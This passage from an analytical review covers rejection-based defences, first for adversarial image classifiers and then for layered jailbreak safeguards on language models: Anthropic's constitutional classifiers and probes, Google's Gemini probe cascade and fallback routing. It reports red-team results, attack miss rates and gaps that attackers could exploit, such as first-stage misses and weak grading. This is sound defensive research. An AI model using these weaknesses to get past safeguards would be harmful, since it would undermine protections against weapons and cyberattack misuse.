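|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

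With γ = 4/255, the pipeline removes 15.9 points of wrong labels and 14.2 points of right ones. If there are no attacks, this is worthwhile only when a rejection does less than 53% as much harm as a wrong label. Raising γ to 8/255 removes another 4.4 points of wrong labels but rejects 17.6 points more images, so the increase is worthwhile only if a rejection does less than 25% as much harm. Frequent attacks would justify accepting more harm from rejections, since accepted errors under attack also fall sharply.

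CARL labels slightly more inputs correctly than the simpler rule at a similar adversarial error, but Pang and colleagues later found CARL weaker than plain confidence.

### Training with a price on rejection

Gradient training can't directly minimise a count of errors and rejections, so it uses a smoother stand-in called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is calibrated if minimising it also minimises the true loss. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, studied calibration for two-class linear classifiers.

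Their true loss assigns the same values as ATRO's, with d for any rejection, including one that an attacker forces. Suppose the classifier rejects scores between −ρ and ρ, and the attacker can shift the score by γ. If positive scores favour the true class, the loss is 0 for an input whose original score is above ρ + γ, d for one between −ρ + γ and ρ + γ, and 1 for one below −ρ + γ.

Shah and colleagues conclude that no convex surrogate is calibrated for this loss, and suggest two non-convex ones without proving that those are calibrated. But their argument requires the surrogate to favour accepting an input as soon as one class is even slightly more likely than the other, which conflicts with the loss itself. If one class has a 60% probability and the loss for rejecting, d, is 0.2, accepting has an expected loss of 0.4, so rejecting is better. The negative result therefore seems to need a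 different proof.

The experiments are also inconclusive. On artificial data with two classes, classifiers trained with the first surrogate were never more than 51% accurate on the points they accepted. With d = 0.2, one of them rejected every point and so had a loss of exactly 0.2, the lowest in that set of results. Rejecting every point always gives a loss of d, so a classifier with a loss above d is worse than no classifier.

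### What happens to a rejected input

A system can respond to a rejection by asking for another image. A new photograph removes an alteration made to a single image file, but not a sticker on a road sign, and every retry gives the attacker another chance. The system can also take a fallback action that doesn't need the label. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that a car could avoid the object or come to a controlled stop.

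Human review can recover the right label, but only while there are enough reviewers. Suppose a team can review 1,200 inputs an hour and normally receives 1,000. If an attacker forces another 500 rejections an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After eight hours, 2,400 inputs are waiting and a new one waits two hours for review. Once the attack stops, the team needs another 12 hours to catch up. An operator might loosen the detector to reduce the load, which would let more ordinary attacks through.

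An attacker can also choose who gets the extra work. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that send each query to a model or to one of several experts. Its targeted attack alters an input so that it goes to a chosen expert, which could overload that person or earn money for an accomplice who is paid per query. The paper's defence, SARD, trains the allocation rule on worst-case inputs. SARD's guarantee concerns what the training loss converges to, so it doesn't certify the allocation of any particular input.

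A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a review system can fail without an attacker. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

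Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the state regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended the service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though not all were at dark signals. A company representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

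Capacity that is sufficient on an average day can therefore run out when many systems request help at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. A similar alert would also help against forced rejections. Reducing requests is riskier during an attack, because the classifier might mislabel some of the rejected inputs.

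## Layered detectors in language-model safeguards

Companies that run large language models also use detectors to stop people from getting help with things like biological weapons or computer break-ins. Developers train the model to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards, can often defeat this training. Detectors therefore check the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and the system can block the exchange. A block corresponds to ⊥, and an accepted error is a harmful answer that reaches the user.

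### Two classifiers that can each block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of Anthropic's system. One classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Both are language models trained on artificial examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The examples include jailbreak attempts, so the training resembles adversarial training, but the attacks are variations on known techniques, not the result of a search for the worst case.

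The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. To set the two thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the whole system's refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

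In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The human test used an earlier prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to deploy.

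### How escalation changes the arithmetic

Either of these classifiers can block an exchange on its own, so each one adds to the false refusals. In later systems, a first stage that uses little compute selects exchanges for a stronger second stage to examine, and the system blocks an exchange only if the second stage also flags it.

As an invented example, suppose a system handles one million exchanges, of which 1,000 are attacks. The first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and 98% of attacks. The second flags 1% of harmless exchanges and 95% of attacks, and the two stages' errors are independent.

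| Rule | Harmless exchanges blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either stage can block | 59,440 | 1 |
| Both stages must flag | 500 | 69 |

Refusing only when both stages raise a flag cuts false refusals from about 6% to 0.05%. But 20 of the 69 missed attacks never reach the second stage, so improving that stage can't catch them. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes the same limit in systems that use a language model to check the findings of a web security scanner. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, because a false flag adds only some computation.

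The gain also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second adds latency but detects little that the first misses.

Rechecking flagged inputs with a stronger model can reduce false positives without missing more attacks. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors for malicious instructions hidden in legal contracts. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked every document, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 rechecked the ones it flagged. The false positive rate fell to 0.00%, and the pair still caught 90.0% of attacks, the same as Haiku alone. Using Haiku alone with a stricter threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.53% and caught 84.4% of attacks. Wan and Yang found no such advantage for their image detector, probably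 because both of its checks used the same features.

### Anthropic's 2026 system, stage by stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works as follows:

1. While Sonnet writes its answer, a linear probe reads the activations from all its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each token. A running average keeps one odd token from triggering a flag.
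2. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. This reads the text of both the request and the answer.
3. The system computes 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score). If the total is too high, it refuses the request or cuts off the answer.

The probe can therefore override the second-stage classifier. Suppose the probe's threshold is −1 and the final threshold is 0. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3, the total is 0.85 and the system blocks the exchange, although the classifier alone would have released it. If the probe gives −2, the system releases the exchange without running the classifier, even if the classifier would have given it 6 and brought the total to 1.6.

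The training data has one label for each exchange, but a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The probe's loss accounts for this by giving more weight to tokens with high scores:

loss = Σ w_t · L_t, where w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s).

Here z_t is the score at token t, averaged over 16 tokens, L_t is the usual classification loss at that token, and the sum in the denominator covers all positions s. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. A low score on a harmless opening therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

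For an earlier two-stage version, which used a small language model instead of the probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from past red-teaming (tests in which people try to break the system). The first threshold therefore depended on known attacks, whereas developers of image detectors usually set thresholds on unaltered images.

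In December 2025, they began a month-long shadow deployment of the version with the probe, in which it scored real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Some of the flagged exchanges were probably real attacks, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, a hundredth of the 5% common in research on image detectors.

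### Compute cost and red-team results

Unlike in the image pipeline, only flagged exchanges go on to the second stage, so running a lighter stage first saves a lot of computation. In the earlier two-stage version, the first stage used about a third as much computation as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second stage on everything. A probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eightfold reduction from the earlier version, which matches the reported saving. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

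The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is relative to the first.

| System | Compute | Refusals, real traffic | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
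| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's, based on the 0.38% from 2025. The final rate is only about 32% lower than that of the rebuilt original in the table, and the two systems in between refused less often than the final one.

In the red-team tests, participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system, and the maximum reward was $35,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets answers to all eight questions.

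The final system has the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but that rate rests on one success, which is too few to rank the systems confidently. If the final system were only as robust as the two-stage version before it, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be one or none almost half the time. Even at the first system's rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't. The comparison with the first two systems is even less reliable, because Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two.

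Attackers have broken both deployed and experimental versions of these safeguards, including the two-stage version in the table and the one on Claude Fable 5. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 later received a new classifier that blocks the technique used against it in over 99% of cases. That figure applies to a known technique, so it has the same limitation as an image detector's true positive rate on known attacks.

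Some evidence suggests that the probe and classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from past red-teaming, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output. In research on images, however, Carlini and Wagner and later Bryniarski and colleagues got past detectors that read activations, which gives reason to doubt this argument. Their attackers had the model's parameters, which users of a hosted language model do not have, so the probe may owe part of its robustness to secrecy.

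### Google DeepMind's probe with two thresholds

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the request but not on the answer. The cascade has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If it is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request immediately.
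- If it is in between, a separate language model decides.

The language model can't correct the probe's confident false alarms, so the two stages' false positive rates don't simply multiply.

A probe that averages its scores over a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens can miss a short harmful passage. The simplest averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The selected probe, which takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, missed 3%.

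Kramár and colleagues set the probe's own threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. These are some of the results for the probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job:

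| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Automated red-team attacks missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A cascade that sent 8% of requests to Flash had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That result probably came from a different setting, because sending 8% of requests to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if those requests were of average length.

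The probe's miss rate ranged from 2.4% on a set of known jailbreaks to 42.5% on the automated red-team attacks, so no single true positive rate describes it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks for sensitive topics, such as biology, rather than signs of an attack.

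### Answering with a less capable model

A safeguard can send a blocked request to another model, so the user can still get an answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told users when this happened. It did the same with suspected attempts to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model.

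This resembles a routing cascade of image classifiers, but the fallback is meant to limit the harm an answer could do, not to make the answer more reliable. In both, an attack that the detector misses goes to the model where it can do the most damage.

Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable classifiers cover far more subjects. The Fable classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin".

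A wider margin is much like a stricter threshold, but better training can reduce false alarms without simply moving the threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. It says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no rates of missed attacks before and after the change.

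### Guarantees without a perturbation budget

A jailbreak has no perturbation budget. The attacker can write a prompt of any form and almost any length, as long as the answer is still useful. A proof that handled every change of up to five words, for example, would not cover a completely rewritten prompt. These systems therefore have no certified robust accuracy. Tramèr's test for implausible claims doesn't apply either, because it compares robustness at two distances.

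Deciding what counts as an error is also harder. An image test set has a true label for every picture, whereas the red-team studies used language models to grade how much harmful detail each answer contained. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers.

As in the classifier pipeline, a safeguard that can only release or block the model's answer can't create a harmful one. But this doesn't guarantee a useful minimum level of safety, because the model itself has no proven robustness. If the safeguard can switch to a fallback model, the guarantee holds only if that model's answers are safe.

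Refusal rates are easier to establish because developers can measure them on large amounts of real traffic, but they still have to check the rates after deployment. Cunningham and colleagues set the first two systems in their table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On real traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

The evidence on resistance to attacks is mainly how long skilled people take to find one that works. Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make finding them take enough time and resources that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, participants estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the system with separate classifiers. The only one found against the single classifier took 100 hours.
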